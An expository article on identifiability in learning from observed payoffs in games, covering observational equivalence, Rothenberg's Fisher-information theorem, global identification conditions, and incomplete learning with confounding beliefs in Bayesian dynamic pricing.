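# Identifiability in learning from payoffs: what agents in games can and cannot learn from observed outcomes

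## When payoffs can and cannot single out a model

In statistics and economics, an unknown quantity is identifiable if observations could in principle determine its value. This requires each possible value to imply a different probability distribution over the observations, because no amount of data can distinguish two values that imply the same distribution. Koopmans (1949) named the property in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction*, aiming to separate errors caused by a finite sample from limits that would remain even with infinitely many observations.

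Players often do not know the payoffs of their game and have to learn them from results. Drivers learn about a road network from their travel times. A wildlife agency may try to infer what poachers are after from where they go. Such learning often works, but sometimes two quite different accounts of the payoffs predict exactly the same data, and the learner has no way to choose between them.

### Games with an unknown payoff

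A game consists of a set of players and, for each player, a set of actions and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of the players' actions. A strategy is a player's rule for choosing an action, possibly at random, and a strategy profile lists one strategy per player. A strategy is a best response if no other strategy would earn the player a higher average payoff against the other players' strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies.

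*Multi-agent Bayesian Learning with Best Response Dynamics* (Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar, 2021) gives a small example. Two players choose investments q₁ and q₂ between 0 and 1. Each unit of investment returns s + q₁ + q₂, plus noise that averages zero, and investing an amount q costs 3q². The baseline return s is 0, 1 or 2, and the players do not know which. Player 1's average payoff is therefore q₁(s + q₁ + q₂) − 3q₁². Player 1's best response is to invest (s + q₂)/4, and in equilibrium both players invest s/3. If s is 1 and both players know it, each invests 1/3, but if they wrongly believe that s is 2, each invests 2/3.

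The number s is this game's payoff parameter, the unknown quantity that determines how actions map to payoffs. In general, a payoff parameter can be a number or a vector. A model here is a function that takes a parameter and a strategy profile and returns a probability distribution over what the learner observes. Wu and colleagues write this as φˢ(y|q), the distribution of payoffs y when the parameter is s and the players use the profile q. The learner never observes s, so it can learn about s only through draws from this distribution.

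### Parameters that no data can separate

Two parameters are observationally equivalent if they give the same probability distribution over everything the learner observes. The true parameter is globally identifiable if no other parameter in the parameter space is observationally equivalent to it. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, describe the same idea with sets. Observational equivalence sorts the parameters into classes, and the model is identifiable when every class has only one member.

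Suppose a driver takes the same two-segment route to work every day and observes only the total delay, which is the sum of the two segments' average delays plus noise. The driver's payoff is minus the total delay. In one candidate model, the segments' average delays are 3 and 2 minutes; in another, they are 4 and 1. Both models predict an average total of 5 minutes and, if the noise has the same distribution under each, the same distribution of totals.

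Say the driver starts out 70% confident in (3, 2) and 30% confident in (4, 1). Bayes's rule multiplies the odds between two candidates by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability density of the new observation under one candidate divided by its density under the other. If f is the density of the noise and y is today's delay, then

odds after today = (0.7 / 0.3) × f(y − 5) / f(y − 5) = 7/3.

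The ratio is 1 for every value of y, so each trip multiplies the driver's odds by 1. The belief stays at 70/30 however many trips the driver makes.

A Bayesian learner with a proper prior (one whose probabilities sum to one) can always compute a posterior, even when payoffs cannot single out a model (Poirier 1998, *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*). For some quantities, however, that posterior equals the prior.

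This is easy to miss in practice because beliefs about a non-identifiable quantity can still change. If the driver also considers a third candidate, (4, 2), with a prior of 50%, and the priors on the other two are scaled down to 35% and 15%, the driver initially thinks it 65% likely that the first segment takes 4 minutes. If the true average total is 5, (4, 2) is gradually ruled out, and that probability falls to 30%. The driver has learned only the total, and the belief about the first segment changed because the prior linked the two. Florens and Simoni state the general rule: given the identifiable part of the parameter, the data never change the prior on the rest, although a prior that links the two parts can shift the overall belief. A change in belief about a quantity is therefore poor evidence that the data identify it.

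Engineers meet the same difficulty when they try to infer delays on individual links of a communication network from end-to-end measurements. Ma, He and colleagues, in *Identifiability of Link Metrics Based on End-to-end Path Measurements*, note that if two links always appear together on the measured paths, the measurements give only the sum of their delays. Each path supplies one linear equation, so recovering every link's delay takes as many linearly independent paths as there are links. The driver has only one equation for two unknowns. Ma and colleagues prove that with only two monitors (nodes where measurements start and end) and paths that never revisit a node, it is impossible to recover every link's delay in a network with two or more links. In their sample network of eleven links, three monitors and eleven well-chosen paths are enough, but removing one particular monitor makes full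 recovery impossible.

### Too little data, weak identification and wrong models

A driver who has made only five trips may also be unable to choose between candidates, simply because there is too little data. For example, (3, 2) and (4, 2) predict average totals of 5 and 6 minutes, so they are not observationally equivalent, and the driver will be able to tell them apart after enough trips.

The time needed depends on the gap d between the two means and the standard deviation σ of the noise. For normally distributed noise, each observation adds d²/(2σ²) on average to the log odds in favour of the truth. *Optimal Best Arm Identification in Two-Armed Bandits with a Fixed Budget* (2022) gives this quantity as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, and Wu and colleagues show that it is also the rate at which belief in a wrong parameter decays. With a gap of 1 minute and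 a standard deviation of 2 minutes, it equals 1/8, so shifting the odds by a factor of 100 takes about 37 trips. With a gap of 0.1 minutes it takes about 3,700 trips, and with a gap of 0.01 minutes, about 370,000. In general, the learner needs on the order of σ²/d² observations.

The same scaling appears in bandit problems, in which a learner tries several actions ("arms") to find the best. *Covariance Adaptive Best Arm Identification* (2023) gives the standard bound as a sum of terms σ²/(gap)², one for each inferior arm. Aronow, Kallus and Lopatto (2026), in *A positive resolution of the gap-entropy conjecture*, proved that for normal noise of variance one, the best achievable number of samples is essentially H × (log(1/δ) + E), up to constant factors. Here H is the sum of the inverse squared gaps, δ is the tolerated probability of error, and E depends on how the gaps spread across different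 scales. The pattern does not depend on normal noise. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) recall in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* that the number of samples needed to tell any two distributions apart is of order one over their squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart they are. This number grows without limit as the distributions approach each other, and if they coincide, no number of samples can distinguish them.

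A parameter is weakly identified when it is identifiable but close to that limit. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) uses the term only for cases in which the usual large-sample formulas misstate an estimate's precision, not for every estimate with a wide margin of error. Weak identification is a matter of degree and depends on the sample. A parameter may be weakly identified with 100 observations and strongly identified with 1,000. Enough data therefore overcomes weak identification, but more data does not help the driver choose between (3, 2) and (4, 1).

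From inside the learning process the two can look the same. A belief that has hardly moved after 200 trips is consistent with a gap of zero and with a gap of a hundredth of a minute. The way to tell is to work out what distribution each candidate predicts and compare them, which requires no data at all. (For smooth models the information matrix, which measures how sharply the likelihood responds to small changes in the parameter, does part of this work.)

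Claims about identifiability assume that the model class contains the true model. If the true average total is 8 minutes and every candidate predicts 5 or 6, the driver will become ever more certain of a candidate that predicts 6. The observations distinguish between the candidates, but all of them are false. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) study learners with this problem in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*.

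### Narrowing the candidates to a set

An agent that cannot identify a parameter can usually still learn something about it. The driver, for example, began with three candidates and ended with two. When the data rule out some values but leave more than one, the parameter is partially identified, and the values observationally equivalent to the true one form what Lewbel calls the identified set. If the driver allows the delays to be any non-negative numbers, the identified set contains every pair that sums to 5, so the first segment's delay can be anything from 0 to 5 minutes. Further knowledge can shrink this set without any new trips. If the driver knows that roadworks add at least 3 minutes on the first segment, its delay must be between 3 and 5 minutes.

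There are two ways to handle such a set. One is to keep the original parameters and put bounds on them, an approach that the notebook page *Partial Identification of Parametric Statistical Models* (2007) associates with the economist Charles Manski. The other is to rewrite the model in terms of the parameter combinations that the data determine and drop the rest. In the driver's case, this means keeping the total and dropping the split.

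A learner may be able to identify the quantity it needs even when it cannot identify the full model. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols* (2026) gives the condition that all observationally equivalent models must assign that quantity the same value, however much they differ elsewhere. Koopmans gave an early example of a market in which demand depends on this year's income and last year's. The data determine the ratio of the two income effects but not the effect of price.

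The driver needs only the total to predict tomorrow's delay on the same route. But suppose a new road opens that replaces the first segment and always takes 3.5 minutes. The total is not enough to decide whether to take it. Under (3, 2), the new route takes 5.5 minutes and the driver should stay on the old one; under (4, 1), it takes 4.5 minutes and the driver should switch.

### What the learner observes

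Trying the new road would also resolve the ambiguity for a driver, since averages of 5.5 and 4.5 minutes are easy to tell apart. So would checking the clock where the two segments meet. Checking the clock changes what the driver observes but not the roads or the delays, so identifiability depends on the observations as well as the model. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) defines identifiability as a property of the relation between what one observes and what one wants to learn. The bandit literature has names for the driver's situation without and with the clock reading. In the routing problem of *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a learner with "bandit feedback" sees only the total cost of the chosen path, while a learner with "semi-bandit feedback" sees the cost of each edge along it.

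Koopmans showed that identification can depend on assumptions as much as on measurements. Suppose an economist records price and quantity in a market where demand and supply are straight lines that shift at random. Adding two-thirds of the demand equation to one-third of the supply equation produces a new equation that fits every observation, so the economist cannot tell from the data whether it is the true demand equation. Now suppose the economist also records rainfall and assumes that it affects supply but not demand. Any mixture of the two equations then includes rainfall, so it cannot be the demand equation. If the assumption is correct, the demand equation is identifiable, but the supply equation still is not.

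Studies of learning in games differ in what the learner observes. Wu and colleagues assume a public information system, such as a navigation app, that receives everyone's strategies and payoffs and broadcasts a shared belief. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, consider an observer who sees how a "follower" responds to the strategy of a "leader" but sees no payoffs. They prove that in some games the responses to one fixed leader strategy are not enough to find a good strategy for the leader, even with unlimited data, so they let the leader vary its strategy. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026), the learner chooses the size of the payments it offers, and each player's reaction puts an upper or a lower bound on an unknown payoff quantity.

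| What the learner observes | Example | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Its own payoffs | The driver's total delay | The split between the segments; other players' payoffs |
| Everyone's payoffs | The public information system in Wu and colleagues | Differences that appear only at strategies nobody plays |
| Actions only | Responses to one fixed leader strategy in Bergerault and colleagues | The follower's payoffs against other leader strategies; any constant added to all its payoffs |
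| Responses to interventions it chooses | Varying the leader's strategy in Bergerault and colleagues; varying payments in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* | Whatever none of the available interventions affects |

Even within one row, the answer can depend on how the players behave. Two parameters are payoff-equivalent at a strategy profile if they give the same payoff distribution when the players use that profile, even if they give different distributions at other profiles. In the investment game, the information system receives the return on each unit invested, which reveals s at every profile. Suppose instead that the players see only their own payoffs, and that both invest nothing. Each then earns exactly zero whether s is 0, 1 or 2, so they learn nothing about s as long as neither invests.

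## Local and global identifiability

A learner with three candidate parameters can compare their predictions pair by pair, but if the payoff parameter can be any real number or vector, there are infinitely many pairs. *Identification in Parametric Models* (Rothenberg, 1971) made the problem manageable by isolating the smaller question of whether any other parameter close to the true one is observationally equivalent to it.

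A parameter θ₀ is globally identifiable if no other parameter in the whole space is observationally equivalent to it, and locally identifiable if this holds within some neighbourhood of θ₀. Global identifiability implies local identifiability, but the reverse often fails. Local identifiability is easier to check because derivatives at a single point are usually enough.

### Fisher information and Rothenberg's theorem

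Let f(y; θ) be the probability density of an observation y when the parameter is θ. The score s(y; θ) is the gradient of log f(y; θ) with respect to θ, so it measures how quickly the log-likelihood of y changes as θ moves. The Fisher information matrix is

I(θ) = E[s(y; θ) s(y; θ)ᵀ],

where the average is over observations generated at θ. In regular models the score averages zero, so this is also its variance. For a direction v in the parameter space, vᵀI(θ)v is the mean squared rate at which the log-likelihood changes as θ moves in that direction. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) accordingly describe Fisher information as a measure of how sensitive the distribution is to small changes in the parameter. The matrix is singular, meaning that its determinant is zero, exactly when this rate is zero in some direction.

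The formula is simple for payoffs with normal noise. If y = m(θ, q) + ε, where q is the action, m is the mean payoff and ε has a known variance σ², then

I(θ) = ∇m ∇mᵀ / σ²,

where ∇m is the gradient of the mean payoff with respect to θ.

Rothenberg proved that a regular point θ₀ of a regular model is locally identifiable if and only if the information matrix I(θ₀) is nonsingular. A model is regular if the parameter space is open, the set of possible observations does not depend on θ, the density is smooth in θ, and the information matrix is finite and continuous. A point is regular if the rank of the information matrix (the number of linearly independent columns) is constant in a neighbourhood of the point.

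The proof has two halves, and a later note with the same title, *Identification in Parametric Models* (2022), gives both in full. First suppose that θ₀ is not locally identifiable. Then some sequence of other parameters θ₁, θ₂, … converges to θ₀, and each gives every observation the same likelihood as θ₀ does. By the mean value theorem, the log-likelihood of each observation has zero slope somewhere on the line from θ₀ to each of these parameters. A subsequence of the directions of these lines converges to a limit v, and the slope at θ₀ in direction v is zero for every observation. So vᵀI(θ₀)v = 0, and the matrix I(θ₀) is singular.

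If the matrix is singular and has constant rank near θ₀, then at every nearby θ there is a direction v(θ) in which the log-likelihood does not change. Because the rank is constant, v(θ) can be chosen to vary continuously with θ, so we can follow these directions from θ₀ along a curve that solves dθ/dt = v(θ). The log-likelihood of every observation is constant along this curve, so every point on it is observationally equivalent to θ₀, including points arbitrarily close to θ₀.

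Only the second half uses constant rank. *Multi-Threshold Sampling* (Qiu and Xie, 2026) makes the same point in a more general theorem about sensors that record when a signal crosses a threshold: full rank is sufficient for local identifiability, and constant rank matters only for the converse. In a regular model, a nonsingular matrix therefore establishes local identifiability, but a singular matrix is not enough to rule it out without also checking that the rank is constant nearby.

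### Three payoff models

In each of the following models, a player takes a fixed action q > 0 and observes a payoff with normal noise of known variance σ².

Suppose the payoff is y = θ²q + noise. The mean payoff has slope 2θq in θ, so the information is 4θ²q²/σ². If the true θ is 3, the information is positive, so 3 is locally identifiable. But θ = −3 gives the same distribution of payoffs, so 3 is not globally identifiable, and more data will never change the odds between 3 and −3.

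**y = θ₁θ₂q + noise.** One can think of θ₁ as a worker's skill and θ₂ as the quality of the tools. The gradient is q(θ₂, θ₁), and the matrix is

I(θ) = (q²/σ²) × [ θ₂², θ₁θ₂ ; θ₁θ₂, θ₁² ],

with the semicolon separating its rows. The determinant is θ₁²θ₂² − θ₁²θ₂² = 0. If the truth is (2, 3), then (1, 6) and (4, 1.5) fit equally well, and so does (2.01, 2.985…), which is very close to the truth. Even local identifiability fails. The curve from the proof is easy to find here. The log-likelihood does not change in the direction (θ₁, −θ₂), and following that direction from (2, 3) gives the points (2eᵗ, 3e⁻ᵗ), whose product is always 6. The player can learn the product and nothing else.

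Suppose y = θ³q + noise and the true value is θ = 0. The information is 9θ⁴q²/σ², which is zero at θ = 0, but θ = 0 is still globally identifiable because no two real numbers have the same cube. The theorem does not apply because the rank of the information is 0 at θ = 0 and 1 everywhere else. The slope of θ³ is zero only at θ = 0, so no curve of equivalent parameters passes through that point.

The first two models also have irregular points. In y = θ²q, the information is zero at θ = 0, but 0 is globally identifiable because no other number has a square of zero. In y = θ₁θ₂q, the information matrix is zero at (0, 0), and (0, 0) is not even locally identifiable, because it predicts the same payoffs as every other point on either axis, however close. So a singular information matrix at an irregular point does not determine whether the parameter is locally identifiable.

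The 2022 note *Identification in Parametric Models* uses the squared Hellinger distance between the payoff distributions under θ and θ₀ to explain why a locally identifiable parameter can have zero Fisher information. For normal payoffs with variance σ² whose means differ by d, this distance is 1 − exp(−d²/(8σ²)). A parameter θ₀ is locally identifiable exactly when the distance is positive at every other nearby value of θ. The Fisher information is four times the curvature of the distance at θ₀, so it reflects only second-order changes. In the cubic model at θ₀ = 0, the distance grows like θ⁶ near zero. It is positive everywhere except at zero, but its curvature there is zero.

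When the information at the true θ is zero, the player can still learn θ but needs far more data. Suppose q = σ = 1, the true θ is 0, and the player wants to rule out θ = 0.1. The mean payoffs under these two values differ by only 0.001, so shifting the odds by a factor of 100 takes about 9.2 million observations, compared with about 920 in the linear model y = θq + noise. After N observations, the error in estimating θ³ is of order N^(−1/2), so near zero the error in θ itself is of order N^(−1/6), and halving it takes 64 times as much data. Writing the model in terms of φ = θ³ makes the information q²/σ² at every point, which helps a player who needs to predict payoffs but not one who needs θ itself.

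The theorem can also fail when the set of possible observations depends on the parameter. If payoffs are uniform between 0 and θ, the score is −1/θ at every possible payoff, so its variance is zero. But θ is globally identifiable, because the largest observed payoff approaches θ as the data accumulate. The 2022 note analyses a similar case, a procurement auction in which the lowest possible winning bid depends on the unknown parameter of the bidders' costs. This violates Rothenberg's conditions, but the Hellinger distance shows that the parameter is still identifiable.

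### How the actions change the information

The information matrix depends on q as well as θ, and this is where learning from payoffs differs most from textbook estimation. Suppose a firm sells a quantity Q at the price P = α − βQ + noise and knows neither α nor β. The gradient of the mean price with respect to (α, β) is (1, −Q), so one observation gives

I = (1/σ²) × [ 1, −Q ; −Q, Q² ].

The determinant is Q² − Q² = 0, so the rank is one. Selling the same quantity N times multiplies the matrix by N, which leaves the rank at one. If the firm always sells 4 units at an average price of 6, the lines 10 − Q and 14 − 2Q both fit, as does every other line with α = 6 + 4β.

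Now suppose the firm sells Q₁ on one day and Q₂ on another. For independent observations the matrices add:

I = (1/σ²) × [ 2, −(Q₁ + Q₂) ; −(Q₁ + Q₂), Q₁² + Q₂² ].

The determinant is [2(Q₁² + Q₂²) − (Q₁ + Q₂)²]/σ⁴, which simplifies to (Q₁ − Q₂)²/σ⁴. It is positive whenever the two quantities differ, so any variation in output makes both parameters identifiable. With n observations, the determinant is n times the sum of squared deviations of output from its average, divided by σ⁴.

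The firm learns faster when its output varies more. With one observation at each output, the natural estimate of β has variance 2σ²/(Q₁ − Q₂)². If σ is 1, outputs of 4 and 5 give a variance of 2, while outputs of 4 and 4.1 give a variance of 200. The parameters are identifiable in both cases, but the firm needs a hundred times as much data with the second pair to estimate β as precisely.

*Genealogical Reinforcement in Branching Processes* (2026) uses the general version of this argument in a model of family trees: the summed matrix is nonsingular if and only if the gradients from the separate observations span the parameter space. A learner who has k unknown parameters and observes one payoff per round therefore needs k actions with linearly independent gradients. Similar rank conditions also affect what a learner can infer about an opponent's payoffs from the opponent's play.

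Varying the action does not always help. In y = θ₁θ₂q, the gradient is q(θ₂, θ₁), which points the same way for every q, so the rank stays at one however many values of q the player tries. An action whose payoff depends on a different combination of the parameters, such as θ₁ alone, would help.

The rank also depends on what the learner records. For the driver, the total delay has the gradient (1, 1) on every trip, so the matrix has rank one. The clock reading adds the gradient (1, 0) and raises the rank to two. Qiu and Xie prove that no fixed processing of the data can raise the rank again after information has been lost, but processing does not always lower the rank. In one of their models, the time at which a signal first crosses a single low threshold is enough to identify four parameters under suitable conditions. However, estimates based on four probabilities of that crossing time had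 substantial errors in their simulations.

Some definitions of identifiability exclude actions that reveal nothing. Hong, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2018), in *Global Identifiability of Differential Models*, require only that a parameter be identifiable for almost all parameter values and inputs. In one of their examples, a quantity grows at rate θ₁ from a starting level θ₂. If θ₂ is zero, the quantity stays at zero and θ₁ never affects the data, but they still count θ₁ as identifiable because zero is an exceptional starting level. This is reasonable for an experimenter who can pick inputs freely, but riskier in a game, where players choose actions for their payoffs and may settle on the exceptional ones.

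### Finitely many candidates

Many models of learning in games, including that of Wu and colleagues, give the players a finite list of candidate parameters. The true parameter is then always locally identifiable, because a small enough neighbourhood around it contains no other candidate. Fisher information does not help here because there are no nearby candidates to compare. Checking global identifiability still requires comparing the true candidate's predictions with those of each of the others. For the list {−3, 1, 3} in the model y = θ²q, the only equivalent pair is −3 and 3, which both predict y = 9q.

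A finite list can make a model look better identified than it is. Suppose a player in the product model considers only (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2). Their products are 1, 2 and 4, so payoffs distinguish all three and each is globally identifiable, but only because the list leaves out (2, 1), (4, 1) and the rest of each curve. If the player chose the list for convenience and has no evidence against the missing values, the player's eventual certainty about θ₁ comes from the list rather than the payoffs.

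### Conditions for global identifiability

With a continuous parameter, a nonsingular information matrix does not rule out an equivalent parameter value far away. *The LAN property for McKean-Vlasov models in a mean-field regime* (2022), a statistical study of large interacting systems, remarks that there is no hope of a general result linking global identifiability to the matrix, except in very specific cases. Some of these cases are common, however.

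In the simplest case, mean payoffs are linear in the parameters, as in the demand example. Their gradients then do not depend on θ, so the matrix is the same at every θ. If it has full rank, only one value of θ solves the equations, so local and global identifiability coincide.

The study notes *Rothenberg (1971)* give two further cases from Rothenberg's article. In one, each parameter equals the average of some known function of the data. The firm that sells two different quantities is an example, since β is the average of (P₁ − P₂)/(Q₂ − Q₁) and α is the average of P₁ plus βQ₁. Equivalent parameters give the same averages, so they must be equal.

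The other case is an exponential family, in which the log density is a sum of terms αᵢDᵢ(y), plus one term that depends only on the data and another that depends only on the parameters. If the information matrix is nonsingular throughout a convex set containing the parameter space, every parameter is globally identifiable. This is because the matrix is the derivative of the map from the parameters to the averages of the Dᵢ, and a map whose derivative is symmetric positive definite throughout a convex set never takes the same value twice. The model y = θ²q has this form when the parameter is θ² but not when it is θ, which is why θ² is globally identifiable and θ is not.

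Outside these cases, the number of parameters matters. Komunjer (2007), in *Global Identification In Nonlinear Semiparametric Models*, notes that a single parameter is globally identified if the relevant average is strictly increasing or strictly decreasing in it. On an interval, a slope that is never zero guarantees this. With two parameters, the corresponding condition is not enough, as her standard counterexample shows. In terms of payoffs, suppose two actions have mean payoffs eᵃ cos b and eᵃ sin b, with a and b unknown. After one trial of each action, the information matrix is e²ᵃ/σ² times the identity matrix, so it is nonsingular at every parameter value and the trials are equally informative in every direction. But adding 2π to b leaves both mean payoffs unchanged, so infinitely many parameter values are equivalent to the true one, and each is locally identifiable.

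Komunjer rules out such cases by requiring the map from parameters to averages to be proper. When the parameters can be any real numbers, this holds if the averages go to infinity whenever the parameters do. The map in the counterexample is not proper, because b can grow forever while the payoffs keep going around a circle. A smooth map from k unrestricted parameters to k averages is one-to-one if it is proper and its Jacobian determinant is never zero. Her own theorem also allows the determinant to be zero at some points, as long as it never changes sign and each value of the averages corresponds to at most countably many parameter values. The cubic model passes this test because its slope, 3θ²q, reaches zero without changing sign. The model with average θ²q fails because its slope changes sign.

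Properness may not ensure global identifiability if the parameter space or the set of achievable averages has a hole in it. Qiu and Xie prove that the two are equivalent when the matrix has full rank everywhere and the set of achievable distributions has no such hole. Suppose the mean payoffs are a² − b² and 2ab, where (a, b) can be anything except (0, 0). The achievable pairs of payoffs then fill the plane except for the origin. The matrix is nonsingular everywhere and the map is proper, yet (a, b) and (−a, −b) are equivalent.

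These conditions are harder to check than Rothenberg's local one, which requires taking derivatives at one point. A global check must show that a system of nonlinear equations has no second solution anywhere in the parameter space. Komunjer calls the earlier sufficient conditions "overly strong" and reports that much of the literature has simply assumed identification instead. Hong and colleagues give an algorithm for models built from rational functions. It picks a parameter at random, computes the data that parameter would generate, and uses computer algebra to look for other parameters that generate the same data. Its answer is correct with a probability that the user sets in advance. They stress that efficient methods for checking local identifiability already existed and that the remaining difficulty was checking global identifiability.

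Even local identifiability is harder to establish when the payoff function does not come from a known formula, because the unknown is then a whole function. Chen, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2014), in *Local Identification of Nonparametric and Semiparametric Models*, extend the full-rank condition to such models. They find that full rank is often not enough without further conditions, because nonlinear effects can overwhelm the linear ones that the rank measures.

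### Parameter space and action space

So far, "local" has referred to the parameter space, where a candidate is close to the truth if its parameter values are close to the true ones. Candidates in a game can also be compared by how much of the action space they agree on. This is independent of their distance in parameter space, because two candidates can agree at many actions even when their parameters are far apart, or disagree at almost all actions even when their parameters are very close.

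The demand curves 10 − Q and 14 − 2Q cross only at Q = 4. Wu and colleagues study a two-firm market with two candidate demand curves that cross in this way. At the crossing point, both curves give the same price but have different slopes, so they imply different price changes if output rises by one unit. A firm could therefore predict its current revenue perfectly and still be wrong about whether to expand.

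Candidates can also agree throughout a neighbourhood of the current action. Suppose a road takes 5 minutes until traffic reaches an unknown capacity c, after which the delay grows with every extra car. At a traffic level of 2,000 cars, every capacity above 2,000 predicts 5 minutes, and so it does at 1,900 or 2,050 cars if the capacities under consideration are all above 2,050. Wu and colleagues give a zero-sum example in which player 1's mean payoff is

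(max(|q₁ − q₂|, s) − s)² − 2q₁²,

and s is 1, 3 or 5. At q₁ = 0 and q₂ = 0.5 the first term is zero for all three values of s, and it stays zero after any small change in either action. If player 2 moves to q₂ = 2, the first term becomes 1 when s = 1 and remains zero otherwise. Within the neighbourhood the candidates agree on slopes as well as levels, so they also agree about which small deviations would pay.

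Two candidates can agree on a neighbourhood but differ elsewhere only if the payoffs have something like a kink or a threshold. Two different polynomials of degree k in one action agree at no more than k points, so if mean payoffs are such polynomials, two candidates that agree on an interval agree at every action.

| Where the candidates agree | Some equivalent candidates are arbitrarily close to the truth | All equivalent candidates are some distance from the truth |
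|---|---|---|
| At one action | All demand lines with α = 6 + 4β, at Q = 4 | 10 − Q and 14 − 2Q as the only two candidates, at Q = 4 |
| Throughout a neighbourhood of the action | Road capacities, when traffic is well below all of them | s = 1, 3 or 5 in the zero-sum game, near (0, 0.5) |
| At every action | θ₁ and θ₂ in y = θ₁θ₂q | θ and −θ in y = θ²q |

Here "equivalent" means payoff-equivalent at the actions in the first column, and only in the last row are the candidates equivalent whatever the player does. (Partial monitoring, a framework for learning from indirect feedback, has its own terms "local observability" and "global observability", which concern whether feedback lets a learner compare actions.)

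Each row requires a different experiment. The firm can separate its demand curves by moving output slightly away from 4, although a very small move will take a lot of data. The drivers would have to load the road until it slows down, because small changes in traffic will not reveal its capacity. To tell θ from −θ, the player needs a different kind of observation or some prior knowledge, such as the sign of θ, because no choice of q will help.

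## A single learner whose choices limit the evidence

A firm that always sells 4 units cannot tell apart two demand curves that cross at 4, although choosing a different quantity for a single day would give it useful evidence. Learners usually choose actions for their payoffs rather than for the information they provide, so a parameter can stay unidentified because the learner never runs the experiments that would identify it.

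### Declining to experiment

Suppose action A pays 0.5 for certain, while action B pays either 0.8 every time or 0.2 every time. The agent assigns probability p to B paying 0.8 every time. One trial of B would show which payoff it gives, but playing A gives no information about B because the two possibilities are payoff-equivalent at A.

Trying B yields 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p on average. A myopic agent, which cares only about the current round, therefore never tries B if p is below 0.5. It plays A, receives the 0.5 it expected, keeps the same belief and so faces the same choice in the next round. If B actually pays 0.8, the agent earns 0.3 less than it could in every round.

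Now give the agent a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, so that a payoff n rounds ahead is worth δⁿ times as much as the same payoff today. Trying B costs 0.3 − 0.6p in the current round. With probability p the agent discovers that B pays 0.8 and gains 0.3 in every later round, which is worth 0.3δ/(1 − δ) today. The trial is worthwhile if

0.3pδ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.3 − 0.6p, or p ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

At δ = 0.9 the threshold is 1/11, and at δ = 0.99 it is 1/101. Patience lowers the threshold but never brings it to zero. An agent with δ = 0.9 and p = 0.05 will never try B. This is the right decision given its belief, because the payoff it expects to lose by trying B is greater than the value of the information it would gain.

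Noisy payoffs can also lead the agent to abandon B when it is the better action. Suppose B pays 1 with a probability that is either 0.8 or 0.2, and otherwise pays nothing. The agent starts at p = 0.5. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by 4, and each failure divides them by 4. With δ = 0.9, B stops being worth playing at a belief of about 0.16, so the agent gives it up permanently once failures outnumber successes by two. If B is the better action, this happens with probability (0.2/0.8)² = 1/16. With δ = 0.99, the agent continues until failures lead by three, and the probability falls to 1/64.

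Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, brought this problem to economics. He considered a seller who chooses from a finite set of prices and discounts future profit. In general, the seller's optimal policy need not eventually find the best price, because with positive probability the seller stops sampling that price after finitely many trials. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, trace the name "incomplete learning" to this result.

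### Confounding beliefs

A belief is confounding if the agent's optimal action under it produces data that cannot distinguish between the parameters the agent still considers possible. In the first version of the two-action case, every p strictly between zero and the agent's threshold is confounding.

This problem can also affect agents with many actions. A seller who can choose any price in a range can experiment by moving the price by a cent, whereas an agent with only two actions cannot try a little of B. Confounding beliefs still arise for such sellers, and those who start with other beliefs can be drawn towards them.

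*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) studies a seller who quotes a price to one customer at a time and sees only whether the customer buys. In its linear example, the probability of a sale at price x is 1.4 − 0.9x under model 0 and 0.8 − 0.3x under model 1, and prices range from 0.5 to 1.5. Revenue is highest at a price of about 0.78 under model 0 and about 1.33 under model 1. A price of 1 is uninformative because both models give a 50% chance of a sale there, so neither a sale nor a refusal favours either model.

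Let q be the seller's belief in model 1. A myopic seller maximises expected revenue from the next customer, which means charging

(1.4 − 0.6q) / (2(0.9 − 0.6q)).

This equals 1 when q = 2/3. A seller with that belief charges 1, learns nothing, and charges 1 again.

A seller is unlikely to start at exactly 2/3, but its belief can converge there from elsewhere. Harrison and colleagues prove that when both demand models are linear, the myopic seller's belief can never jump from one side of the confounding belief to the other. They also show that beliefs converge under any pricing policy. Suppose the seller starts at q = 0.5 and model 1 is true. The belief should rise to 1, but it cannot get past 2/3, so it is certain to converge to 2/3.

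If model 0 is true, the belief may go to 0 or get stuck at 2/3. A Bayesian's expected future belief equals the current one, so averaged over both models, 0.5 = (2/3) × Pr(stuck), and the seller gets stuck with probability 3/4. The seller always gets stuck under model 1, which contributes 1/2 to this probability, so model 0 contributes the other 1/4. Since model 0 itself has probability 1/2, a seller facing model 0 gets stuck half the time.

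A stuck seller earns 0.5 per customer, while a seller who knows the truth earns 0.544 under model 0 or 0.533 under model 1. The stuck seller loses only 6% to 8% of the ideal revenue, but the loss continues with every customer. In simulations by Harrison and colleagues, the cumulative loss grew linearly, and after 500 customers it equaled the ideal revenue from about 27 customers.

An uninformative price does not always create a confounding belief. The paper's second example uses S-shaped (logit) demand curves, which cross at a price of 0.95. Expected revenue has two peaks, and which one is higher changes as q passes 0.54, so the myopic price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12. Even a myopic seller therefore learns the truth, because it never charges 0.95, and the expected error in its belief shrinks exponentially.

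The linear case also has remedies that lose little revenue. The seller can rule out prices within some fixed distance of the uninformative one, or charge a set experimental price whenever the belief comes close to 2/3. Harrison and colleagues prove that either rule keeps the total expected loss below a constant, however many customers arrive. With the best settings they tried for the second rule, the average loss over 2,000 customers equaled the ideal revenue from 4.1 customers. With the same trigger but an "experimental" price of 1, it equaled the ideal revenue from 144 customers.

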